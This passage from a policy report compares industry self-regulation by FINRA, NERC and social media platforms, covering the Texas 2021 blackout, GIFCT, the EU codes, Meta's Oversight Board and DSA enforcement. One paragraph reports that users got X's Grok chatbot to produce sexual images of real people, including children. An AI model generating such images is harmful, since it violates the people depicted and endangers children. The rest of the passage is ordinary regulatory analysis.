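The study shows that many repeat offenders stayed in the business despite compulsory membership and FINRA's power to ban people. FINRA could legally have removed more of them, though how many it should have removed depends on how serious their offences were. The study doesn't show whether FINRA has made advisers more or less honest, because there is no comparable group of American brokers outside its system, and a regulator that looks harder will find more misconduct.

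### Voluntary standards on the grid

American utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Utilities on a connected grid depend on one another, because a failure on one company's lines can overload its neighbours' lines within minutes. They can also free-ride, for instance by not trimming the trees under their lines. NERC wrote standards for running the grid safely, but it could not fine companies that ignored them.

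On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy hadn't cut back far enough. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators didn't realise how many lines they were losing. The failure spread through eight states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory and penalise violations.

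NERC had been asking Congress for legally enforceable standards since the late 1990s, and Congress agreed in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates the interstate power trade, put NERC in charge of the standards in 2006 and approved the first 83 in March 2007. They became enforceable that June, almost four years after the 2003 blackout. Violations could now bring fines of up to $1 million per day each, which NERC had previously had no power to impose. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before.

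It's difficult to tell how much safer this made the grid. The United States hasn't had a blackout as large as the 2003 one since, but 38 years passed between the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, so two decades without one could be luck. In September 2011, with binding standards in force, a chain of failures still cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico.

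### Texas, February 2021

The 2005 law made standards enforceable, but someone still had to write them. For years NERC had no binding standard that required power stations to prepare for cold weather.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1989 | Cold shuts down power stations in Texas, and state regulators recommend better preparation |
| February 2011 | Cold shuts down power stations again, and rolling blackouts reach 3.2 million Texas customers |
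| August 2011 | FERC and NERC staff recommend better preparation, which NERC later covers in voluntary guidance |
| July 2019 | After another cold spell in 2018, FERC and NERC staff recommend a binding standard |
| February 2021 | Texas suffers its worst blackouts |
| August 2021 | FERC approves the first binding cold-weather standards |
| December 2022 | Cold causes rolling blackouts in the south-eastern United States |
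| April 2023 | The first cold-weather standards take effect |
| October 2024 | A stricter standard on protecting equipment from freezing takes effect |

In February 2021 the Texas grid operator cut demand by up to 20,000 megawatts to stop the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 died, many from hypothermia or carbon monoxide poisoning.

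FERC and NERC staff investigated afterwards and counted 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states that broke down, failed to start or had to reduce their output. Frozen equipment caused 44% of these failures, and fuel problems, mainly with natural gas, caused another 31%. Of the freezing failures, 81% happened at temperatures above the minimum the unit's owner said it could withstand. The owners' assessments were badly wrong, and no binding national standard required anyone to test them.

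Free-riding is only part of the explanation. Wholesale power prices in Texas reached $9,000 per megawatt-hour during the storm, so a plant that kept running could make a lot of money. Many owners had a strong financial reason to prepare and still didn't do enough. They may have thought such cold too unlikely to justify the expense, although similar cold had shut down plants ten years earlier.

A binding standard would probably have prevented some of the failures, but not the shortage of gas. NERC's standards cover power stations and transmission lines but not gas wells and pipelines, many of which also froze or lost power.

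Writing standards is also slow. Industry experts draft them, and the companies that would have to follow them must then approve them by a two-thirds majority. NERC was already working on a cold-weather standard when a freeze in Texas led to 210 deaths, yet the first such standard took effect more than two years later. Before it did, another storm hit in December 2022, and at its worst about 90,000 megawatts of generating capacity in the eastern United States and Canada was unexpectedly out of service.

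FERC shares the blame for the delay, because the 2005 law lets it order NERC to propose a standard on a specific subject, and it could have done so in 2011. But FERC can't rewrite what NERC proposes and, according to Thomas, can't impose consequences for an inadequate response.

### What legal force added

In both industries, a careless firm couldn't legally escape the rules by not joining, and breaking them could cost it a great deal of money. This solved the problem that had defeated the chemical industry's early code.

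The law did much less to make the regulators act quickly. FINRA can change a minor rule at once, but the NASD ignored the pricing convention for four years after its own committee discussed it. NERC made its advice about cold weather a requirement only after a decade and two disasters. In each case, the firms that would have to change had a large say in whether the rules changed or who enforced them. Adding outsiders to the board, as the NASD did in 1996, is a sensible response, but FINRA's public governors didn't prevent its failures over Stanford and Madoff. Those failures had more to do with poor communication and timid examiners.

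### The constitutional limit

The American constitution limits the power Congress can give a private regulator. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body with a statutory regulatory role generally needs a government body to supervise it, as National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) explains. The Supreme Court set out the basic rule in two coal cases. In 1936 it struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. In 1940 it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices, because a government commission made the final decision.

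FINRA has faced a challenge under this doctrine since it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah. FINRA had sanctioned the firm in 2022 and later accused it of continuing to break the rules. Alpine argued that FINRA was either a private body with too little government oversight or in effect part of the government, in which case its officials hadn't been appointed as the Constitution requires.

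On 22 November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA may not expel Alpine until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or the time to ask for a review has run out. According to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, the court treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because it would force Alpine to close its securities business, and a later SEC ruling couldn't undo the damage. The order was preliminary, so the court decided only that Alpine was likely to win its argument about expulsion. It didn't decide the question about appointments.

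One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have gone much further. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* reports that he disagreed with the majority's view that the SEC's power to reconsider FINRA's decisions from scratch afterwards was usually enough oversight. If other courts adopted his view, FINRA might have to get government approval before punishing anyone. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025.

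The ruling slows FINRA in the cases where speed may matter most, because a brokerage that is stealing from its customers can now stay a member while the SEC reviews its expulsion. The SEC can still go to court to stop the firm sooner. The ruling also gives honest firms some protection against an industry body that wants to put them out of business, and the NASD's treatment of small-order firms suggests that this danger is real.

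NERC may be more vulnerable than FINRA to another version of the argument. Thomas notes that some courts think the government supervisor must be able to edit a private regulator's rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a new horse-racing regulator, partly because the Federal Trade Commission could only approve or reject its rules. Congress quickly gave the commission the power to change them. The SEC has that power over FINRA's rules, but FERC still lacks it over NERC's standards. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper in which the law professor Kevin Frazier warns that advocates of similar bodies may not fully acknowledge these barriers.

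## Content moderation by technology platforms

Social media companies spent most of the past two decades deciding for themselves which posts to remove, whereas American brokers and power companies must now obey their industry's regulator. When governments complained about terrorist videos, hate speech or false stories, the companies responded with a shared database, codes of conduct and, in Meta's case, a private board of appeal. The European Union has since brought two of the codes under a law with large fines, so we can compare similar promises with and without legal force.

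### Why governments left content to the platforms

Early internet law protected companies from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, someone defamed by a Facebook user can generally sue the user but not Facebook. The law also protects a platform's decisions to take posts down. The EU's rule, from 2000, was narrower and protected a company that hosted illegal material only if the company didn't know about it or removed it quickly after finding out. Governments also couldn't make the company monitor everything its users posted. According to the European Commission, the EU kept the liability rules and the ban on general monitoring in its Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022.

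Legislators also had practical reasons to hold back. Users post far more than any court or agency could review, and posting a swastika may be a crime in Germany but protected speech in the United States. Much of what worries governments, such as most false claims about vaccines, is legal. An American official who ordered a platform to delete such claims would usually violate the First Amendment, but the platform itself is free to delete them and often wants to, because advertisers don't like appearing next to them.

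Platforms can remove too little content or too much. Boeing had a financial interest in checking too little, but a platform that wants to avoid trouble with a government may delete lawful posts. It loses almost nothing by doing so, and the users who posted them have little power to object.

### A shared database of terrorist material

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, while the British and French governments were threatening to make platforms legally liable for extremist material. Its main tool is a database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from files and used to identify copies. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add the hash to the database without sharing the video itself. Other members check the hashes of their users' uploads against the database. The better hashing methods still find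 a match if someone has slightly cropped or compressed the file. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove a matching post.

By the end of 2024, GIFCT's hash-sharing database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts (GIFCT, 2025). Sharing hashes costs companies very little, and a small company without its own terrorism analysts benefits from the work of YouTube's. A member that uses other companies' hashes without contributing any is free-riding, but it does the others little harm.

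The attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 showed both the use and the limits of this method. A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 or so got onto the site before they were removed. People kept editing the video, which helped it get past the filters. Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 distinct versions with other companies.

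GIFCT's members then created a procedure for alerting one another during such attacks. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that they used it seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025. Use may have increased because there were more attacks or because members were more willing to use the procedure, which GIFCT revised in 2025.

The size of the database is a poor measure of success because it doesn't reflect how many uploads matched, how many people would otherwise have seen them, or whether any of those people would have turned to violence. The size also depends on what one counts. For example, Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps a separate list, has hashed 213,512 pieces of content using an archive of 53,990 files.

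A shared database can also spread one company's mistake to the others. An Islamic State video has the same hash whether a recruiter or a journalist posts it. When YouTube began using its own software to find extremist videos in 2017, it deleted channels that documented the war in Syria. A similar error in the shared database would be hard for outsiders to spot because they can't freely inspect it. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, a research centre on terrorism has recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent, and GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025.

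Leslie Miller of YouTube, who sits on GIFCT's operating board, says in the organisation's *2025* (2025) that its resources "provide tangible value". YouTube uses these resources, so she should know their value, but she isn't independent of GIFCT.

### Testing platforms with notices

In May 2016 the same four companies agreed with the European Commission to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours, and to remove posts that broke the companies' own rules or national law. Unlike the early chemical industry code, this one was tested by outsiders. For about six weeks, organisations across the EU reported posts they considered illegal, often without identifying themselves, and recorded how the companies responded.

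| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The share of posts removed more than doubled in about a year, much faster than the EU could have passed a law. But the companies made this improvement under a voluntary code while Germany, one of their largest European markets, was making part of it compulsory. Germany's 2017 law set fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal properly with complaints about illegal posts.

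The later decline is harder to explain. The last of these tests ended in May 2022, so the decline began before Elon Musk bought Twitter that October. The EU was writing the DSA at the time, so the prospect of a much stronger law did not keep the platforms at their earlier standard.

Changes in the average removal rate between rounds may partly reflect how the notices were divided among platforms. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that 36 organisations sent 3,634 notices in the 2022 round, 30% of them to Twitter. YouTube removed 90.4% of the posts reported to it, Facebook 69.1% and Twitter 45.4%. Without Twitter, the average would have been about 70%. The organisations had sent 4,543 notices the year before, according to eucrim's *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*. They don't choose posts at random, so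 the results can't show how much hate speech was on any platform.

The removal rates also don't measure how many lawful posts the platforms removed. A company that deleted everything anyone reported would score 100%. Some of the posts left online may also have been lawful. Facebook disagreed with the organisations about 15.5% of the notices they sent it, which could account for half of the posts it didn't remove. A better test would include lawful posts among those reported and count how many of them were removed.

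The 2022 round found that platforms removed a much smaller share of posts reported through the channel open to everyone than of posts reported through a special channel for trusted organisations. The gap was 25.4 percentage points, up from 13.5 in 2021. Organisations often used the special channel to report posts that a platform had left online after an ordinary report, so platforms were probably treating the two kinds of report differently.

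The next results came in April 2026, under a revised code. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that the platforms kept their promise to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours. But every tested company except X (formerly Twitter) disputed a significant share of the notices or classed them as errors, and many errors seem to have come from organisations using the wrong reporting channel. The method had also changed too much to compare these results with the earlier ones, so they don't show whether the decline has continued.

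### Promises about disinformation

Unlike at least some hate speech, most disinformation is legal, so the EU's code on disinformation called for few content removals. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed it in 2018, promising to label political advertisements, close fake accounts, cut off advertising money to sites that spread falsehoods and help researchers. They also reported on their own progress, but the Commission complained that their reports were too inconsistent to compare.

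The strengthened EU Code of Practice on Disinformation of June 2022 contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. It called for regular reports with figures for each country, but each company still chose which commitments to accept.

The large numbers in these reports are easy to misread. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta says it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It also estimates that fake accounts rose from about 4% to 5% of Facebook's daily users. The problem apparently got slightly worse even though Meta acted against many more fake accounts.

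Twitter left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, seven months after Musk bought the company. The Commission had already criticised Twitter's first report under the new version of the code for containing too little data. The code had no penalty for leaving. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, responded that fighting disinformation would become a legal duty under the Digital Services Act that August.

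On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users. Since 2016 it had paid outside organisations to check posts, and it showed a post to fewer people if these organisations rated it false. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its efforts had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) points out that Meta gave no data on its error rates. Outsiders therefore could not check whether he was right.

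The programme outside the United States didn't end that day, but Meta said in its report for the second half of 2025 that, in line with the January announcement, it was still evaluating whether the practices described there should apply to its products. Google went further in January 2025 and told the Commission that it wouldn't add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos.

### Meta's Oversight Board

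The Oversight Board began work in 2020, when Meta was still called Facebook. Meta funds it through a trust. Its members include academics and people with long careers in the media. They choose cases from appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and Meta must carry out their rulings. The Board can also recommend changes to the rules for billions of users, but Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* notes that these recommendations aren't binding.

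The Oversight Board hears a few dozen cases a year, a tiny share of Meta's decisions, so its advice matters far more than its rulings. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the company had no rule allowing an indefinite suspension. Facebook then set a two-year limit.

The Board depends on Meta for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing. In 2021 the Board complained that Facebook hadn't been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. The public learned the system's size from documents leaked to a newspaper.

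By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it can. *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a post on the anonymous blog Mr Branding, cites a Board figure that 75% have actually been implemented. That would be much more impressive, but it needs a better source. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes an upward trend, but it combines full and partial implementation.

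Meta's appendix on individual recommendations lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as having no further updates. It presumably leaves out recommendations that Meta dealt with in earlier years, so it doesn't disprove the higher figures, but it does show how many of the recommendations still open were promises rather than completed work.

All these percentages count minor and major changes equally. After one recommendation, Meta told more users when it had removed their posts because of a government report. After another, it largely ended its ban on calling certain people "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". The ban had applied to a lot of innocent speech.

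Meta chooses when to ask the Board for policy advice, so it can avoid advice on the decisions that matter most. It did not ask for the Board's advice before announcing its biggest change, the January 2025 overhaul, which also loosened its rules on insults against gay people and women. In April the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and made 17 recommendations. At Meta's request, the Board is now considering how the company should extend user-written notes to other countries.

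### Codes with a law behind them

The DSA puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population (Peers, 2026). Each year these companies must assess the risks their services create, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and submit to an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their annual worldwide revenue.

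This is self-assessment under a supervisor, like the banks' use of their own risk models. Each platform hires and pays its own auditor, much as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long a platform can use the same auditor, but an auditor can still hope to keep a client by being lenient.

The Commission and a board of national regulators brought the hate speech code under the DSA in January 2025 and the disinformation code a month later. Platforms still don't have to sign either code, and signing doesn't prove that they obey the law. But the codes are now a benchmark for judging whether a very large platform has done enough about its risks, and its auditors must check whether it keeps its commitments. The Commission can also take into account a platform's refusal to join without a good explanation. X signed the revised hate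 speech code but has stayed out of the disinformation code.

By early December 2026 the Commission had preliminarily found a breach of the DSA in 20 cases, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, and had fined three companies.

| Company | Date | Fine | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements, and barriers to researchers |
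| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | Illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Illegal products |

None of the three fines punished a platform for leaving hate speech or disinformation online. X's case was about transparency and design. X gave paying subscribers the blue badge that had once meant Twitter had confirmed the holder's identity. Its reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). The case took almost two years after formal proceedings opened. The Commission argues that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake.

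AliExpress is the clearest example of a weak self-assessment. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the European Commission found the company had overstated how well its systems detected and removed illegal products. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said its risk management was sound.

A company can also leave a risk out of its risk reports. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X got its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok made at least 23,000 sexual images of children. X had by then submitted three yearly risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 but hasn't announced a decision.

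The threat of a fine has changed some products. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make illegal content easier to report, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that users will need two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and that Meta will drop a warning that they should consult a lawyer first. Meta has four months to make these changes, and anyone will be able to check the number of clicks.

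A promise to improve a whole system is harder to check. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan for its advertising archive and researchers' access, even though the board of national regulators considered it insufficient. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* says X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit.

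Several cases are still open. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's recommendations draw users into harmful "rabbit holes". On 3 December it made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the Commission describes millions of advertisements that users saw billions of times, and criticises Meta's risk assessment and countermeasures. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August, so OpenAI will have to assess and audit its risks under the same rules.

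### How much depended on pressure

The case for the voluntary schemes is that they were fast and cheap. The companies had a working database of terrorist material within about a year of announcing it, and the share of reported hate speech they removed rose from 28% to 70% over a similar period. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020 and issued its first fine under it five years later.

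Critics reply that the companies kept their promises only as long as governments pushed them. Meta's decisions about fact-checking support this view. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, where no law required it and the incoming president disliked it, but not in the EU, where the DSA was in force. This is close to a natural experiment, since the same company made both decisions at the same time. But Meta may have wanted to try user-written notes in one country first.

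Other evidence fits this view less well. Hate speech removals fell between 2020 and 2022, while European pressure was increasing, and Twitter left the disinformation code only three months before the DSA's duties began. The strong opinions of Twitter's new owner influenced the company more than the Commission's disapproval did.

The hash database has lasted longer than the promises to check facts, probably because it is cheap, hardly any advertiser or politician defends terrorist videos, and each company keeps control of what it removes. EU law may also have helped. Since June 2022, it has required platforms to remove terrorist material within one hour of an official order.

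### Censorship without a law

Voluntary schemes may achieve too little, but civil liberties groups also object that they let governments restrict speech without passing a law. The European Commission negotiated the 2016 hate speech code with four companies, and no parliament voted on it. The digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now walked out of the Commission's talks in protest when it announced the code. Under the code, a company first compares a reported post with its own rules, which may forbid more than the law does. If the company deletes a lawful post, its author has no government decision to challenge in court.

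Danielle Citron, an American law professor, warned in 2018 of "censorship creep", in which a vague definition of extremism could later expand to cover legitimate political speech. She argued that companies had adopted content moderation commitments because European officials threatened to legislate.

American courts have had to decide when official persuasion becomes coercion. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A month later it dismissed a case about the Biden administration's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs hadn't shown a strong enough link between those contacts and the harm they claimed. The Court therefore didn't decide whether the contacts were coercive. That August, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that senior administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to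 remove posts about Covid-19, and that he regretted not objecting more openly.

The objection is strong against the early codes, especially because their tests never measured wrongful removals. It's weaker against the DSA, which elected legislators debated and passed. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws and requires platforms to explain removals to users and let them appeal. But its list of risks includes harm to public debate and elections, which lawful speech can cause. A company worried about a fine of 6% of its revenue may decide that deleting a doubtful post is safer than defending it.

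The American vice president, JD Vance, said X was fined for refusing to censor, according to TRT World's *EU hits X with $140M fine, risking possible US backlash*. This is wrong about the fine, which wasn't for failing to remove anything. But the Commission made the charge harder to rebut by keeping its decision secret. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026. When a European research group asked why the Commission hadn't published it first, the Commission answered that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate, according to Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*. The decision is now on the Commission's website.

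## What separated the stronger records from the weaker

The table compares seven of the arrangements. Its last column rates how well the evidence ties the outcome to the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the industry did | Who checked | Sanction | What the state kept | Measured outcome | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's 737 MAX design | Made most findings that the design met FAA rules | Boeing employees | Loss of the delegated authority | The type certificate, and the power to take work back | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Firm on Boeing, weak on delegation in general |
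| Nuclear peer inspections (INPO) | Set and checked standards above the legal minimum | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Bad grades in front of peers, costlier insurance, suspension | Licensing, its own inspections, the power to shut a plant | Automatic scrams fell from 6 a year at a typical plant to 0 at most plants | Firm that plants improved, weak on INPO's share |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Wrote and followed a code beyond the law | Mostly each company itself | Pressure from other executives | All its powers over pollution and safety | Emissions fell no faster than at non-members, accidents probably fell | Fairly firm on emissions, weak on accidents |
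| Banks' own risk models | Estimated the risks that set their capital | The bank, with supervisors reviewing its models | Higher capital, or loss of permission | The formula and the approval of models | Estimates too low, often most at banks short of capital | Firm, from three separate studies |
| Stockbrokers (NASD, later FINRA) | Wrote rules, examined and punished members | The body's own examiners | Fines, bans, expulsion | SEC oversight, including power to change rules | Regular expulsions, but wide spreads and two huge frauds lasted for years | Firm on the failures, weak on the overall effect |
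| Power grid (NERC since 2007) | Wrote and enforced reliability standards | NERC | Fines of up to $1 million a day per violation | Approval of standards, and the power to order new ones | No blackout as large as 2003's, but at least 210 deaths in Texas in 2021 | Weak, because large blackouts are rare |
| Platforms' hate speech code, 2016–2022 | Decided which reported posts to remove | Outside groups that sent test reports | None under the code | Laws on illegal posts | Removals rose from 28% to 72% of reported posts, then fell to 64% | Firm on reported posts, none on the total amount of hate speech |

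The nuclear industry has the best record of these cases, and the Boeing 737 MAX and the banks' models have the worst. Six features of the arrangements might explain the differences.

### A shared fate

Before 1979, an accident at one nuclear utility could already have harmed the others, but the utilities didn't act on that shared risk. Officials later described each utility of that time as an "island unto itself", according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 made the utilities see how much one company's accident could hurt the rest, and they founded INPO within months. This fits the theory that firms restrain one another when they expect one firm's failure to hurt them all.

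Shared fate doesn't explain the chemical industry's record nearly as well. Barnett and King found that an average accident between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care lowered the share prices of other companies in the same business by about 1.1%, compared with about 0.3% before Bhopal. The companies' fates were therefore substantially linked, but members of Responsible Care didn't cut their emissions faster than non-members.

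Once the programme began, an accident at one company caused negligible losses for the others, whether or not they were members. A company could benefit from the industry's better reputation without joining, and members had less reason than before to worry about one another's plants.

Firms may also defend a common interest at the public's expense. Nasdaq dealers all gained from wide spreads, and some harassed colleagues who quoted narrower ones. A shared fate helps explain why industries set up these schemes, but it does not predict whether they work.

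### Few firms that don't compete

In 2010, 26 utilities ran the 104 American power reactors, few enough that their chief executives could meet in one room. There, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told them every site's grade. In INPO's early years, utilities sold electricity at regulated prices, so a utility lost little by telling another how to fix a generator. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill expected oil companies to find such cooperation harder, because they are more varied and have technology they want to keep from competitors.

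But competition did no visible harm in nuclear power. The reactors sold around 2000 became safer on Hausman's estimate, though *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* made corrections that reduced the estimated improvement. In her summary for the LSE, Hausman adds that other researchers had found that output at these plants rose by 10 percentage points, so they ran more without having more unsafe events. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that researchers also found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation in American aviation and railways or British nuclear power, though they warned that rapid change could create hazards.

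Coal ash is a better counterexample because it also involves electric utilities. They had opposed regulation of the ash, a toxic residue from power stations, and instead followed a voluntary plan from their own industry group, while the EPA held back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Utilities had no more reason to compete over ash than over reactor safety, but no equivalent of INPO or the NRC oversaw ash.

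### Outcomes that people can count

Scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns, are useful to inspectors because they used to happen often and rarely did much harm. A utility with six a year could soon see whether a new maintenance routine was working, without waiting for a serious accident. Bank supervisors got a similar early signal from exceptions, the days when a bank's trading losses exceeded its model's estimate. Nobody had a comparable count for MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, before the first crash.

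Toxic releases were also easy to count. Publishing the figures didn't make Responsible Care's members improve faster than other companies, but it let outsiders discover that the programme was failing. Frequent data make a bad scheme easier to detect and fix if someone uses the data.

Counting outcomes can also create false confidence, because those that are easy to count may reveal little about rare disasters. King and Lenox measured emissions partly because accidents were too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. Davis-Besse had top ratings from the NRC five years before its operator found the corroded reactor head.

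### Inspectors who don't depend on the firm

The Gujarat experiment provides the best evidence for any of the six explanations, and the European Central Bank's review of banks' models is consistent with the experiment's results.

Inspectors can be independent while working inside the organisation they inspect. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the US Navy created the SUBSAFE safety programme. Under SUBSAFE, the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical office has approved, and a third office enforces compliance. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. By January 2011, it hadn't lost any that SUBSAFE had certified, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported. Submarines presumably improved in other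 ways too, but the Navy avoided Boeing's arrangement, in which the company's managers supervised the people who approved its designs.

INPO's record suggests that a checker's independence doesn't fully explain which records were stronger. Its inspectors come from the industry, but they identified the bad management at Peach Bottom before the NRC closed the plant. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it can hire people who know the work. Outside certification had no measurable effect on accidents at Responsible Care's members, and an FAA inspector approved the aircraft with the missing bolts. Independent checkers have less reason to lie, but they can still miss faults they don't understand or can't see.

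The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports King's argument that effective programmes need third-party verification, credible sanctions, sophisticated stakeholders and transparency. INPO fits this list poorly because it keeps its grades from the public. But it shares them with the plants' insurer and tells the NRC about serious problems, and both can put more pressure on a utility than most members of the public can.

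### A penalty that firms can't escape by leaving

Twitter faced no penalty for leaving the EU's disinformation code. Lenox explains that this weakness is common, because competitors can't lawfully punish a firm that doesn't consent. Lobstermen in parts of New England used a cruder penalty, cutting the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished.

INPO's members can legally leave, but a departing utility would have to promptly tell the nuclear insurer NEIL and show how it would replace INPO's oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss ending the utility's cover. By 2011 no utility had left. NEIL also charges higher premiums to plants with lower INPO ratings. Insurance doesn't always have this effect. Trout notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers, though a mutual insurer owned by the utilities is presumably less tempted to do so.

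The Texas blackouts are the main evidence against relying on penalties, because NERC could impose fines but had no cold-weather standard to enforce. At the NASD, the dominant dealers used penalties against firms they disliked. Penalties that firms can't avoid help only if the rules are good and someone catches the violations.

Where safety saves firms money, as it probably did with accidents at chemical plants, a scheme may not need penalties at all.

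### A regulator that understands the work

Boeing employees did nearly all the analysis of MCAS, and the two FAA employees who reviewed it were relatively unfamiliar with the underlying systems, according to Brookings. The FAA reviewers were in a poor position to challenge Boeing's assumptions. The SEC similarly approved four investment banks' risk models before it had finished inspecting the banks.

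The NRC had its own inspectors and could use what INPO knew. King and Lenox say that INPO had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. Hausman thinks the NRC also explains why competition didn't make plants less safe. Owners in competitive markets lose a lot of money when a plant stops running, so they have a strong reason not to give the regulator grounds to close it.

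But expertise didn't stop the NRC from letting Davis-Besse postpone its inspection, or the SEC from taking years to act on its own suspicions about Stanford. Government agencies also can't expect to know as much as the industry, a goal the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called "illusory" for offshore drilling. Agencies do need enough expertise to recognise a serious warning, and managers who will act on it.

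### Hiding a danger and failing to see it

Some safety failures happen because someone hides a danger or skimps on dealing with it, and others because nobody sees the danger. *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections* (Kidd, 2022) argues that an industry regulating itself has a less severe knowledge problem than a government would, though its members also have interests of their own. If this is right, delegation makes most sense where ignorance is the main danger and firms gain little by hiding what they know.

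Banks seem to have underestimated their risks mostly by choice, since the bias was often worst at banks that were short of capital. But Northern Rock collapsed partly because it didn't foresee that every funding market could close at once, and none of its stress tests included that scenario. A larger fine for misreporting wouldn't have made anyone think of it.

In many of the cases, someone knew about the danger, but the person who could have acted on it was unaware. Boeing's chief project engineer hadn't heard about the simulator result, nobody had clearly warned staff at Three Mile Island about the valve problem at Davis-Besse, and the SEC's letter about Stanford stayed in the NASD's Dallas office. These failures can involve both will and knowledge, since people may withhold bad news or not realise who needs it.

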